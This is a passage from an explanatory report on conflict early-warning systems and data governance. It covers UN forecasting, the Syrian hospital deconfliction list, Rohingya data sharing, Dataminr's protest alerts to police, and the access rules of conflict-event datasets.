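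Albrecht gives several reasons for this. The quality of SAGE's records varies between places and over time, and they describe events without the people or conditions behind them. As with Umati's count of hate speech, closer monitoring of one valley could register in a model as more violence there. The mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo also simplified its form by merging many Mayi-Mayi militias into a single category, so a model could link attacks by unrelated groups. Albrecht warns that even a slight change in categories can change who a model predicts will commit violence. A government fighting rebels therefore has a strong interest in which attacks the UN labels "terrorism".

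Forecasting could also endanger the people who supply information. UN analysts often depend on local informants, and armed groups may attack anyone they suspect of talking to the UN. If a militia knew that informants' reports determined where peacekeepers went, it would have more reason to look for the source. Deleting the informant's name may not be enough, because a report about a meeting of six people, for example, leaves the militia with only a few suspects.

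The privacy problem extends to people who never gave the UN any information. Albrecht cites the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, who points out that a prediction about one person or group comes mostly from data about others. A model might flag a village because of what happened in similar villages, and anonymizing the original records would not protect the flagged village.

Some parts of the UN were less cautious. The UN Development Programme was building dashboards that used machine learning and "predictive technology" to detect early signs of crisis. Some UN offices bought social media tools from private companies, including Dataminr, which the next section covers. Albrecht doubts that such tools are precise enough for deciding where to send peacekeepers.

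### What changed by 2026

SAGE has since spread to more missions as part of a larger platform, Unite Aware. The United Nations describes an $876,376 project that installed SAGE in Cyprus, the Central African Republic and South Sudan in 2024–25, along with software for maps, dashboards and patrol planning. The United Nations' *Enhancing Situational Awareness in UN Peacekeeping (Phase 2)* describes a second project, which covers four more missions in 2026, including the one in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This project aims to improve data collection and analysis, but its published plan does not mention a forecasting model.

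UNGSC's *Towards Conflict Early Warning System* describes a predictive model developed by the UN Global Service Centre, which provides technical support to missions, and the Spanish business school ESADE. The model combines public conflict data with factors such as poverty, population density and political representation, and can sometimes estimate the number of deaths in an area. The Centre contrasts it with existing UN applications, which only map incidents.

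Albrecht's finding therefore still seems to hold for SAGE, although it no longer describes the UN as a whole. A model built on public data, like VIEWS, is safer for informants than one built on peacekeepers' confidential reports. But it cannot use what those informants know, which is probably the most useful information the UN has about districts where fighting has not yet started.

Some uses of data to prevent violence do not require forecasting conflict. UN Peacekeeping's *Why Peacekeeping needs digital transformation* describes a flood dashboard in South Sudan, where floods affected more than 700,000 people in 2024 and worsened disputes over land. A flood map can show a mission where displaced herders and farmers may soon compete for dry ground, and the mission does not have to record what anyone said about a militia to make it.

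### Automation bias and trials before use

Automation bias is the tendency to be less critical of a suggestion when it comes from an automated system. Albrecht worries that this bias would make peacekeepers rely too much on forecasts and respond badly when a conflict changes quickly.

Suppose a model flags 14 districts and is right about four of them. Local staff who examined each warning critically might reject seven of the ten false alarms, so that four of the remaining seven warnings, or 57%, would be right. If they trusted the model and rejected only two false alarms, four of the remaining 12 warnings, or 33%, would be right. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the mission sends patrols to five more quiet districts. Staff who trusted the model might also disregard a village leader's warning about a district it had not flagged.

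In the United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower*, Marwala, whose essay on predicting war appears in the introduction, calls uncritical deference to such systems "algorithmic superstition". He proposes combining powerful models with methods whose reasoning people can check. One is rough set theory, which sorts cases into those where conflict is certain, those where it is ruled out, and a boundary region where the evidence is mixed. For example, if every past district with a disputed election and an active militia had seen violence, a new district with both would fall in the first group. If only some had, it would fall in the boundary region, and analysts would know to investigate further. An official could challenge such a rule more easily than a neural network's score of 70%. But "certain" means only that the pattern held in every past case, and there may be very few of those.

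Albrecht's main recommendation is to test models in a controlled setting before anyone uses them in the field, much as regulators require trials of new medicines. The UN Futures Lab or the departments for political affairs and peace operations could run the tests and approve models for wider use. Testers would look for privacy risks and ask people from different political and cultural backgrounds whether the model's categories made sense. They would also have to account for the real burdens that intervention places on particular groups now, while its benefits are only predicted.

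This would be a clear improvement on current practice. The International Peace Institute (2023), a think tank, found that the UN's peace operations department too often introduces new tools before deciding how they will help protect civilians. Trials could show whether a model works on past data and whether staff defer to it too readily. But the comparison with medicine is imperfect, because an armed group, unlike a disease, may change its plans in response to a forecast, and no laboratory test would reveal that in advance.

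Albrecht also wants member states to lead the work and agree on shared definitions. Broad agreement would make poorer states less suspicious of models funded by richer ones, but would also give governments that attack civilians a say in how those attacks are defined.

### The Syrian list of hospitals

In 2014 the UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, set up a voluntary "deconfliction" system in Syria. Aid organisations could give OCHA the locations of their hospitals, clinics and other sites so that armed forces could avoid hitting them. OCHA passed the coordinates to Russia, Turkey and the US-led international coalition without checking them. It did not send them directly to the Syrian government, but expected Russia, the government's ally, to pass them on.

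After strikes on listed sites in north-west Syria, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a Board of Inquiry in August 2019 to investigate seven incidents. According to UN News (2020), the Board wrote a 185-page report and dropped one of the seven sites because it was not on the list. The UN published only a summary, and Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities* reproduces much of it. The table shows four of the incidents, all from 2019.

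| Site | Main strike | Who received the location from OCHA | Who the Board thought responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakaya health centre | 3 May | Russia | Syrian government, "highly probable" |
| Kafr Nabutha health centre | 7 May | Russia | Syrian government and its allies, "plausible" |
| Nayrab refugee camp | 14 May | The coalition and Turkey | Armed opposition groups or Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, "probable" |
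| Ariha child protection centre | 28 July | Russia | Syrian government and/or its allies, "highly probable" |

Russia received accurate coordinates for the three centres. Syria had told the UN that terrorists had taken over every health facility in Idlib province, but the Board found that the Rakaya centre in Idlib was providing health care when the strike hit.

These findings do not confirm the fear that anyone used the list to choose targets. The government and its allies were already attacking the area and could have found a clinic in the middle of a village without the UN's help. At Nayrab, the groups the Board considered responsible for the attack, which killed 11 people, had not received the list. Better evidence would be intercepted orders quoting OCHA's coordinates, or a comparison showing that strikes hit listed clinics more often than similar unlisted ones nearby. The documented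 facts are that the UN gave protective data to a party to the conflict and that the list failed to protect several sites.

The inquiry had serious limits. Al Arabiya's *UN refrains from directly blaming Russia for Syria hospital attacks* (2020) reports that the Board could not get visas to visit the sites and did not name Russia as responsible for any attack. Guterres stressed that the inquiry was not a criminal investigation. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* says there was strong evidence of Russian involvement in some attacks, and criticises the inquiry for overlooking the UN's own failures. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, an advocacy group, criticised the inquiry's narrow mandate.

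The Board did find faults in OCHA's system. OCHA had not consistently shared the list with every intended recipient or asked recipients to confirm that they had it. Some aid organisations thought the list replaced hospitals' existing protection under the laws of war. From September 2019 OCHA plotted each set of coordinates on a map, sent it back to the organisation to check, and asked the armed forces to acknowledge receipt. These changes were sensible, but accurate coordinates are equally useful to a pilot who wants to hit a hospital.

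The Board recommended sharing the list more widely, by notifying the Syrian government directly and involving opposition groups. An army that has acknowledged a hospital's location cannot later claim it did not know the hospital was there, which could help a future prosecution. But the possibility of prosecution does little to protect patients if the army does not fear it. The Board therefore proposed an exception for organisations that formally ask OCHA, for security reasons, to withhold a location from a particular party. This exception is probably the most important part of the recommendation, because local staff are likely to know best whether an army would use the location to avoid their hospital or to attack it.

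The recipients of shared information can also change. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, one of the groups the Board suspected over Nayrab, led the offensive that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, and its leader became president. Any hospital records left in government offices passed to the new rulers.

### Rohingya data passed to Myanmar

In the second case, a government passed refugees' personal details to the state they had fled. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and Bangladesh began jointly registering Rohingya refugees in 2018. The two collected fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of families and home villages. Refugees received a "Smart Card", which they needed to get food, health care and other aid.

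Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, along with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. Myanmar reportedly agreed to accept about 42,000 people, or 5%. UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that the details in lists sent from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration.

UNHCR denies wrongdoing. It says it asked refugees separately whether it could share their data to provide aid and whether it could share the data with Myanmar, and that anyone who refused the second request could still have a card. It also says that no Rohingya were put at risk and that registration helped to establish their right to return. Most Rohingya lack official papers showing that they come from Myanmar, so a record of a family's home village could help them claim that right later.

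The 24 refugees whom Human Rights Watch interviewed gave a different account. Twenty-three said they had understood the registration to be only for a headcount, the card and access to services. The other said an official had asked about Myanmar, but he felt unable to refuse because he needed the card. One man learned from his receipt that someone had ticked "yes" to sharing his data with Myanmar without asking him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

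Twenty-four people cannot represent 830,000, especially since 21 of them were on lists of people Myanmar had approved for return. But an English-only receipt is poor evidence of informed consent. UNHCR staff also admitted that they had not discussed specific risks with refugees before registering them. They had not done a "full-fledged" assessment of the data transfer either, they said, although the agency's policy required one. In November 2018, a UNHCR official told Reuters that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later said that Reuters had quoted the official selectively.

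The transfer and some of the harm are documented. All 21 refugees on the approved lists went into hiding in other camps because they feared that Bangladesh would force them back. As of June 2021, Human Rights Watch had found no forced returns from the camps. Myanmar now holds biometric records of a people it had driven out with mass killing, though there is no evidence that it used the data to find and attack anyone.

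The dispute over consent has continued. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that UNHCR suspended aid distributions in a disagreement over biometric enrolment, and that refugee-law experts thought tying food and health care to enrolment was inconsistent with the agency's own standards. UNHCR said it had identified no specific protection risks from the suspension. Refugees can hardly consent freely to giving a fingerprint if they lose rations by refusing.

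In both cases, the danger came from exact records (a hospital's coordinates in Syria, a person's identity in Bangladesh) and from recipients whom the original owner of the data could not control. Neither case involved machine learning, but a forecasting system trained on such records would carry the same risk, even if its published map showed forecasts only by district. It might also increase the risk by giving more offices a reason to request the records.

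### The African Union and IGAD

The African Union's Continental Early Warning System sends its warnings to member states. Under the 2002 protocol that created the Union's Peace and Security Council, monitoring units in Africa's regional organisations pass data to a Situation Room at the Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa. The head of the Union's Commission uses this information to advise the Council, whose 15 member states decide whether to act. A Council member that is party to a conflict may present its case but then has to leave the discussion, though it can lobby the other members beforehand.

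IGAD, a bloc of states in the Horn of Africa, involves governments even earlier through CEWARN, the warning system it created in 2002. Local monitors report incidents to a national coordinator, usually at a research institute, who forwards the reports to CEWARN's office in Addis Ababa. Each country also has a response unit within its government. CEWARN began with cattle raids and other clashes between herders near borders, which governments could discuss without making serious accusations against one another. The response units can act on these warnings by sending police or elders before a raid, but this arrangement works far less well if the police are the likely attackers.

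Burundi's government blocked the response to a warning. After months of political killings, the Peace and Security Council decided in December 2015 to send 5,000 troops to protect civilians, and gave the government 96 hours to agree. The government refused and threatened to fight the troops as invaders. The following month, African heads of state dropped the plan and sent a delegation for talks. The Council knew of the danger, but most leaders of its member states were unwilling to set a precedent for sending troops into a member state without its consent.

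It is harder to show that anyone softened a warning, because the analysts' advice is confidential. In December 2020, about six weeks into the war in Tigray, the head of the Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, publicly called the Ethiopian government's actions legitimate. The Union is based in Ethiopia's capital. His analysts may have warned him more strongly in private, or they may have softened their warning because they knew it would be unwelcome. Outsiders cannot tell which, but anyone can check where Ethiopia stood in a public country ranking that year.

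The Council has complained in its statements that member states deny credible warnings of crises. The problem extends beyond Africa, since Britain also received private warnings about El Fasher. The Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace* (2026), which reflects on a conference in Stockholm that June, identifies trust, accountability and political will as the field's harder questions and raises the question of whom early warning systems ultimately serve. Confidential warnings work best when the recipient wants to prevent the violence and would lose face if the warning became public.

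### How OCHA reviews predictive models

OCHA offers a process similar to the testing Albrecht wants, but it is voluntary. Its Centre for Humanitarian Data, in The Hague, released a first draft of the process in 2019 and later expanded it to the five steps described in its *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model*.

| Step | Who does it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Submission | The organisation that built or wants to use the model | A "model card" on its purpose, design, accuracy and readiness |
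| 2. Technical review | An independent expert | A list of strengths and weaknesses |
| 3. Implementation plan | The organisation | The actions that a forecast would set off |
| 4. Ethical review | An ethics expert | A table of possible failures and the people they would affect |
| 5. Final report | OCHA staff and the reviewers | Findings and recommendations |

The ethical reviewer lists everyone with a stake in the model, considers how it could fail each of them, and marks the most serious concerns in colour. The reviewer then recommends changes until the remaining risks seem acceptable. The template in the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *A Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019) had rows for the affected population, donors, aid groups and the host government, and columns for problems such as false alarms, bias and "gaming" (manipulating the model).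 It had no row for an armed group that might want to misuse the forecast, though a reviewer could add one. A checklist item in the same draft was whether the model's output was "consistent with government policy in the recipient country". This is a reasonable criterion for flood relief, but a forecast that the government was about to attack civilians would not meet it.

Most evidence of early warning models in use concerns hazards other than violence. OCHA's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Niger* (2023) reports on a completed review of a system that releases emergency money when it detects a high risk of drought. The technical reviewer, from University College London, found that the forecasts had a weak or negative correlation with measured rainfall in northern Niger, and recommended adapting the model to individual areas. The ethical reviewer considered a missed drought worse than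 a false alarm, because the money would pay for activities that help people even in a year of good rain. OCHA also completed a review of a drought trigger in Burkina Faso in 2022.

A false alarm about conflict can do more damage than one about drought because it might bring soldiers into a peaceful district. The Danish Refugee Council's Foresight model, which forecasts how many people will flee a country one to three years ahead, is more closely related to violence. It went through only the first two steps of the review because nobody had yet decided what actions its forecasts would prompt. That was a sensible reason to wait, but the review therefore did not examine how a hostile government might use the forecasts.

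OCHA's assessment of conflict forecasting may explain why there has been little to review. In 2022 its Centre for Humanitarian Data advised against relying on conflict models alone to release aid. Like VIEWS, the models were poor at predicting new conflicts, and the number of deaths they forecast was little help in estimating how many people would need aid. Some models count a single death in a country in one month as conflict, which would be a weak reason to send food to a whole province.

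The review process also has weaknesses that a careless or dishonest organisation could exploit. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023), a study by a non-profit that worked with OCHA on the process, notes that reviewers are volunteers who see only what the organisation submits. An organisation might leave out embarrassing information, and it does not have to make the changes reviewers recommend. Under the 2019 draft, it could also decide whether to publish the results. Poirier's *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics* accurately describes the process as advisory support, since it can help a well-meaning organisation find mistakes but cannot stop anyone from using a dangerous model.

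OCHA still invites organisations to submit models, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Science*. The same page reports that a UN emergency fund has released more than $100 million since 2020 through triggers designed by the Centre and other OCHA offices. Review would probably be more effective if the fund refused to pay out on any model that had not passed it.

### Rules on who may see the data

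The problems in Syria and Bangladesh involved no model, so reviewing models would not have prevented them. OCHA's rules on "data responsibility" are more relevant because they cover any information that aid organisations collect or share during a crisis. The rules implement the IASC's *Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), which UN agencies and other aid organisations agreed on. OCHA updated its rules in January 2025 to match this guidance and a new UN privacy policy, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines*.

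Aid organisations in a country first agree how sensitive each type of data is there. Sharing a hospital's location may be harmless after an earthquake but dangerous in a war, as the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Introducing the Working Draft of the OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* notes. The organisations then write an information sharing protocol that sets out who may receive each type of data. The Syria Humanitarian Country Team's *Syrian Arab Republic Information Sharing Protocol* (2025) uses four levels of sensitivity.

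| Sensitivity | Example | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Low or none | Number of attacks on health facilities in a community | Anyone |
| Moderate | Number of schools or bakeries in a community, without coordinates | The wider aid community |
| High | Which group controls an area | Organisations directly involved in the aid work |
| Severe | Coordinates of public clinics and schools, names of aid recipients, locations of airstrikes | A single organisation, after a formal request and case-by-case approval |

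Before sharing data in the most sensitive category, the two organisations should normally sign an agreement that states the purpose, limits the data to what that purpose requires, and sets when the recipient must destroy it. They also have to agree whether the recipient may pass the data to anyone else. A clause forbidding this could have kept the Rohingya records from Myanmar if Bangladesh had accepted and obeyed it. Staff who manage information may not share it with any authorities unless all the relevant aid organisations have freely agreed.

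The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Data Policy* reports that aid organisations in 21 countries have adopted at least one of the recommended measures since 2021, most often an information sharing protocol. This figure doesn't measure how often people follow the measures. When UNHCR registered the Rohingya, it already had a policy requiring informed consent and a risk assessment.

The Syrian protocol also might not stop another list of hospitals from reaching a hostile air force. It allows organisations to share strictly confidential data, including with governments, under a formal agreement, and deconfliction only works if armed forces receive the coordinates. The requirement that agreements be free from pressure is hard to meet, because aid organisations usually depend on the same authorities for visas and permission to travel. If a ministry breaks its agreement, an aid organisation can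 refuse to share more data, but the ministry will already have the coordinates.

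## Who may use the data: Twitter's surveillance ban, Dataminr and ACLED

Aid organisations can set rules for the records they collect, but many warning systems depend on data owned by others. EMBERS used tweets, for example, and VIEWS uses event data from Uppsala and ACLED. The owners decide who may use the data and for what. Twitter, now called X, made one of the best-known attempts to keep its data from police.

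### Twitter's ban and the firms it cut off

Twitter sold other companies access to its data. In October 2016, its rules barred these companies from knowingly letting anyone use the data to "investigate, track or surveil Twitter users", as quoted by the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California (2016).

Several companies were offering police this kind of tracking. Fortune (2016) reported that Geofeedia and Snaptrends collected location-tagged posts and marketed their tools to police departments and authoritarian regimes. The following month, Fortune (2016) reported that Media Sonar built profiles of users from the content, links and context of their posts. Twitter cut off all three companies, Geofeedia after an ACLU report and Snaptrends after the Daily Dot asked about its police contracts.

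On 22 November 2016 Twitter promised to enforce its ban on surveillance more strictly. Chris Moody, a vice president, wrote that using Twitter's data "to track or profile protesters and activists is absolutely unacceptable and prohibited", Silicon UK reported. The ban covered any company that let the police, or anyone else, use Twitter data for surveillance.

Dataminr was a harder case because Twitter owned part of it. Dataminr had access to the "firehose", the complete stream of public tweets. ACLU's *Twitter Cuts Off Fusion Spy Centers’ Access to Social Media Surveillance Tool* describes the tool Dataminr offered to fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. The Los Angeles centre could use it to search billions of tweets by keyword and location, and some settings let the centre focus on journalists. A brochure advertised the tool's use in monitoring a student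 protest.

After the ACLU found this out, Twitter made Dataminr close the accounts of all 77 fusion centres. Dataminr also promised that no government customer would get features that allowed "any form of surveillance". But police could still receive its news alerts, and the later disputes are about this exception.

### What Dataminr sent to police

Dataminr first served hedge funds that wanted to trade on breaking news. It now sells alerts to newsrooms, companies, armies and police, and Albrecht reports that parts of UN headquarters and some missions use it too. Its software and human analysts pick out posts about sudden events and send customers a short description and location. An alert about a violent crowd could help a UN security officer keep staff away or a police commander send officers there.

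The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, obtained records from the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) that show how police can use such an alert. The records come from a free trial that ran from March to May 2016 and, according to the Brennan Center, was timed to coincide with a May Day protest. In a report published by the Brennan Center (2021), Dataminr described finding a tweeted photo of protesters with a giant inflatable Donald Trump before the street cameras had picked them up. Officers then used a street sign and a restaurant in the photo to point a camera at the exact spot. Dataminr had an interest in making its product look useful, but the example shows that police can locate a crowd without coordinates.

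By 2020 Twitter had made its terms more specific, barring developers from "tracking, alerting, or monitoring sensitive events" such as protests, rallies and community organising meetings. The Intercept's *Police Surveilled George Floyd Protests With Help From Twitter-Affiliated Startup Dataminr* (2020) describes alerts that Dataminr sent to Minneapolis police that spring. One passed on a tweet that read "Peaceful protest at Lake & Lyndale." To another, Dataminr's staff added the block where protesters were standing. The company also kept a schedule of dozens of upcoming protests across the country, with expected times and starting points.

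The LAPD told The Intercept that it had not used Dataminr during those protests. L.A. Taco's *Official Emails Show That LAPD Worked With A Controversial Social Media Surveillance* (2021) reports that hundreds of LAPD emails contradict this. StateScoop reports that police in Washington, DC, had 40 Dataminr licences under a free pilot.

The alerts continued after Elon Musk bought Twitter. The Intercept (2025) obtained LAPD emails from October 2023 to April 2024, in which Dataminr alerted the department to more than 50 protests, many about the war in Gaza. At least a dozen alerts came before the protest began. Some arrived through feeds with names such as "LA demonstrations". On 12 October 2023, a Dataminr account manager emailed three officers about a protest planned for two days later, with a link to a professor's tweet. The automated system had apparently missed it.

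As with EMBERS, the early warnings came from public announcements. Their quality was uneven. Dataminr sent the LAPD angry tweets from Taylor Swift fans about Ticketmaster as "L.A. Threats and Disruptions". A journalist said that in one alert Dataminr blamed protesters for closing a road in Manhattan that the police had closed.

Police received alerts about peaceful protests, even though the platform's rules explicitly put protests off limits. It is not known whether the LAPD used the 2023–24 alerts to plan its response. Police made hundreds of arrests at pro-Palestinian protests in Southern California over the following two years, but no published evidence links an arrest to an alert.

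### Whether an alert is surveillance

Dataminr denies that its alerts are surveillance. In 2020 a spokesperson told The Intercept that one Minneapolis alert was about a blocked junction, which a local newspaper would also have covered. At a staff meeting, an executive contrasted Dataminr with companies that follow a person's posts over time and said its alerts had exposed abuses by police. Twitter agreed the alert service complied with its policy. In 2025 neither X nor Dataminr replied when The Intercept asked how monitoring protests complied with the policy.

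Following people does differ from reporting events, and this distinction fits the 2016 rule fairly well because that rule was about tracking "users", but it does not fit the later wording, which covered alerts about protests whether or not they named anyone. An alert about a blocked junction might count as traffic news, but an alert about a protest two days away would not, because the protest is not yet blocking traffic.

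Dataminr also defends itself by saying that the posts are public. They are, but they become much less private once software can search all of them. Dataminr claims in its own marketing that 30,000 people working around the clock could process only 1% of the data it takes in each day. By that measure, a police force would need three million people to do the same work.

Enforcement was also weak. Twitter wrote the rule, interpreted it and was the only party that could enforce it, while profiting from the sale of its data. It acted in 2016 after outsiders produced evidence and bad publicity, but in 2020 it responded to similar evidence only with a statement of support for Dataminr. That autumn the LAPD tested a different tool, ABTShield, which collected millions of tweets, many about protests and police reform, according to the Brennan Center's *Documents Reveal LAPD Collected Millions of Tweets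 from Users Nationwide*.

Platforms can do more when they choose to, as Meta did in January 2023 when it sued Voyager Labs, another company whose monitoring tool the LAPD had tried. Meta relied heavily on police records that the Brennan Center had obtained. Outsiders discovered most of these cases through American public records laws. In a country without such laws, a platform might never learn how the police were using its data.

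Rules for developers do not stop police from reading social media themselves. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a confidential bulletin issued in December 2025 by the fusion centre in Philadelphia. The centre's staff had reviewed posts by opponents of AI data centres and concluded that extremists were probably interested in attacking the sites. Their evidence included a wish to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to the novel *Dune*. The centre acknowledged that it had no specific information about any planned attack in the area, but it listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of risk. It thus treated protest as a warning sign of terrorism, much as the authorities in Xinjiang treated using too much electricity.

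### Event data

ACLED, Uppsala and GDELT, three of the main sources of event data, now have very different access rules, and ACLED's are the strictest. In 2021 ACLED introduced registration and capped free access for government and civil-society users at six downloads a year (ACLED, 2021). Since 2025 it has assigned users to one of four access tiers based on their e-mail address. It automatically puts anyone with a generic address, such as Gmail, in the lowest tier, where organisations new to ACLED also start until staff have assessed them.

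| | ACLED, open tier | ACLED, research tier | Uppsala | GDELT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | Totals by week and province | Single events, by place and day | Single events, by village and day | Single events coded by software, and fragments of news text |
| Delay | Little | 12 months for single events | Up to a month | As little as 15 minutes |
| Sign-up | Registration | Registration with an institution's address | None for downloads | None |
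| Government use | Needs a licence for some content | Needs a licence | Free | Free |

The two highest tiers, Partner and Enterprise, receive data on individual events every week. According to ACLED's *FAQ*, each record gives the date, coordinates and armed groups involved.

ACLED's current terms date from 8 July 2025. Its *Content Usage Terms* (2025) prohibit any use that may "harm, target, oppress, disparage, or defame" a person or group. ACLED alone decides whether a user has broken them. Its *End User License Agreement (EULA)* (2025) allows it to suspend users and inspect their records, normally once a year. Users must keep those records for two years after they stop using the data, and pay for any audit that finds a breach.

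Neither document mentions armies or police. They need a licence like any other government body, and ACLED seeks them as customers. GovEvents' *Tracking 2026 Global Conflict* advertises a webinar at which ACLED staff presented tools for "defense, intelligence and security communities". An army may well use the data to protect civilians or its own troops. But read literally, the ban on using the data to "target" anyone would also stop an army from using the data to choose whom to attack. Only ACLED can say whether it reads the ban that way.

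ACLED's AI clause mainly protects its business. Users may not train a model that replaces ACLED's products, lets others extract its data or goes beyond their licence. A security ministry with the right licence could apparently still train a forecasting model for internal use, provided it did not target or oppress anyone. In explaining its tiers, ACLED also mentions misuse, but its examples are commercial, such as reselling the data or failing to credit ACLED.

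The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) shares its data more freely, letting anyone use and redistribute its datasets if they cite them. Since February 2026, users who want their software to fetch data automatically have had to request a token by e-mail, giving their name, affiliation and purpose. UCDP says this protects the service from bots and overload. It does little to stop misuse, because anyone can download the same data without a token.

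Uppsala also allows 5,000 requests a day, which is enough to copy its entire main event dataset. The dataset has 417,968 records, so at 100 records per request, a user would need 4,180 requests. The sample record in Uppsala's instructions describes a 2010 attack in Sanaa, Yemen, and gives its location as a particular road near a university.

GDELT, which uses software to turn world news into event data, has the most open terms, allowing free, unlimited academic, commercial or governmental use. One of its datasets breaks articles into fragments, each made up of a word and up to seven words on either side. *Free Access to World News* (Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli, 2026) shows that software can reconstruct the articles from these fragments. If one fragment ends "before the march to parliament" and another begins with the same words, the program joins them, using each fragment's rough position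 in the article to avoid false matches. In a test on 2,211 American news articles, the reconstructed texts were up to 95% similar to the originals. News articles are already public, but a confidential report released in overlapping fragments could probably be reconstructed the same way.

### Satellite images

Governments can cut off access to satellite images even when a private company takes them. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government programme. Maxar, one of the suppliers, confirmed the suspension. Ukraine lost this information while defending itself against an invasion, and Russia still had its own satellites. Researchers who monitor atrocities depend on the same industry, and a government that dislikes their findings could put similar pressure on their suppliers.

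### Six controls compared

Data owners have six main ways to limit harm. The table shows what each one makes harder, who can get around it and how it burdens researchers in poorer countries, who often live closest to the violence.

| Control | What it makes harder | Who can get around it | Cost to researchers in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Anonymous use of detailed records | A ministry with an official address | Those without an institutional address get less data |
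| Licence terms | Misuse by organisations that a court can reach | Armed groups, and states that ignore foreign courts | Audits and legal liability |
| Delay | Acting on current protests or troop movements | Anyone looking for past protesters or permanent sites | No recent events for local warnings |
| Coarser location | Finding a village, clinic or meeting place | Forces already in the area | No picture of risk within a province |
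| Removing names | Making lists of informants or organisers | Neighbours, and anyone who can search for the original text | Sources are harder to check |
| Synthetic data | Identifying people in released images | Whoever holds the originals | Computing power, and real images to start from |

These controls mostly address two of the four routes to harm described in the introduction, acting on a warning and exploiting the data behind it. They do little to stop a security service from copying a method and applying it to its own files, or a government from citing a score to justify arrests it had already planned.

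Identity checks establish where a person works, which is a poor guide to what they intend to do with the data. Under ACLED's rules, a lecturer in Sudan whose university has no working e-mail system would get weekly totals by province, while a researcher at a military academy with its own domain might get data on individual events. Uppsala's token form accepts independent applicants who explain their project, and ACLED could offer them a similar review. This would take staff time, and applicants can lie, but ACLED would at least be considering their purpose.

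Licence terms only work if the owner finds out about a breach, and ACLED may never see a map that an army uses internally. It can cut off a user who refuses an audit, but it cannot retrieve data the user has already copied. ACLED's licence also makes users cover its losses from unauthorised use and sends disputes to courts in Wisconsin. These terms would worry a small charity in Mali far more than a militia, so they may deter careful users more than dangerous ones.

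**Delaying** the release of data does little to protect protesters if the police are willing to wait. An event from March 2026 reaches ACLED's research tier in March 2027, when an organiser may still live at the same address. The delay also weakens early warning, because models like VIEWS rely heavily on recent violence. Some of the delay comes from ACLED's sources, and ACLED says that reports from the UN mission in the Central African Republic reach its dataset about six months late.

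Publishing totals for a larger area instead of exact locations hides an event well when the same total includes many others. If a province had 40 attacks in a week, a reader learns little about any one village from the total. If it had a single attack, a reader could probably find the village in the local news. The data's owner could withhold totals below five, but that would hide the first few attacks in a peaceful province, which are the ones an early warning system most needs to detect.

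**Removing names** protects the people who supply information, and is probably the easiest of the six to justify. The World Bank's *Conflict Location and Trends Monitor* notes that some of ACLED's local sources stay anonymous at their own request, while other records give enough detail to trace the source. Removing a name does not protect someone if the record links to their original post, as the email about the Los Angeles professor's tweet did.

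**Synthetic data** replace real records with artificial ones that have similar patterns. Archbold, Hassan and colleagues (2026) apply this to protest photographs in *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis*. They train an image generator first on pictures of crowds, then on protest photographs labelled for features such as violence. The generator produces artificial scenes with the same labels, which researchers use to train a second model that recognises protests and estimates how violent they are. This method replaces the whole image, including the banners, street signs and other clues that would remain if only faces were blurred.

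The strongest form of protection for such data is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect what is released. For a method *M*, any two datasets *X*₁ and *X*₂ that differ by one record, and any set of possible outputs *S*, it requires:

Pr[*M*(*X*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*X*₂) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* mean more privacy. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, adding one person's photograph could make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Archbold and colleagues did not build this protection into their generator because it makes images of complex scenes much worse. They cite a result that ordinary generators have a weak version of this protection, in which the bound on *δ* is proportional to *n*/*m*, the number of images released divided by the number of training photographs, so releasing twice as many images from the same generator doubles the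 bound. They make no formal promise of privacy and recommend testing for leaks.

Training a model on synthetic images also does not prevent its misuse. A police force could run a protest detector on its own camera footage, even if the detector was trained without images of real demonstrators. Artificial data can help researchers develop an early warning method, but issuing a warning still requires real, recent data.

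A fairer system than sorting users by e-mail address would publish coarse totals for everyone immediately and exact records later, after removing names and the details of shelters and informants. Local researchers could get recent records sooner if people who know the area vouched for them. This would cost more to run, and a government might pressure those who vouch. But it would give data to the people best placed to warn their neighbours. The current tiers exclude many of these people.

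## European law and suppliers' terms: what limits use by states

Unlike a licence, which binds only those who accept it, a law can bind a police force without its agreement. The European Union has regulated AI in more detail than most governments, so its rules are a good test of how far the law can stop a state from misusing a forecast.

Suppose a university in an EU country has a model that forecasts unrest by city and day. It resembles EMBERS, but it uses only news reports and records of past protests, and its output contains no names. The university gives copies to its country's police and intelligence service, and to the interior ministry of a country outside the EU.

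### The police at home

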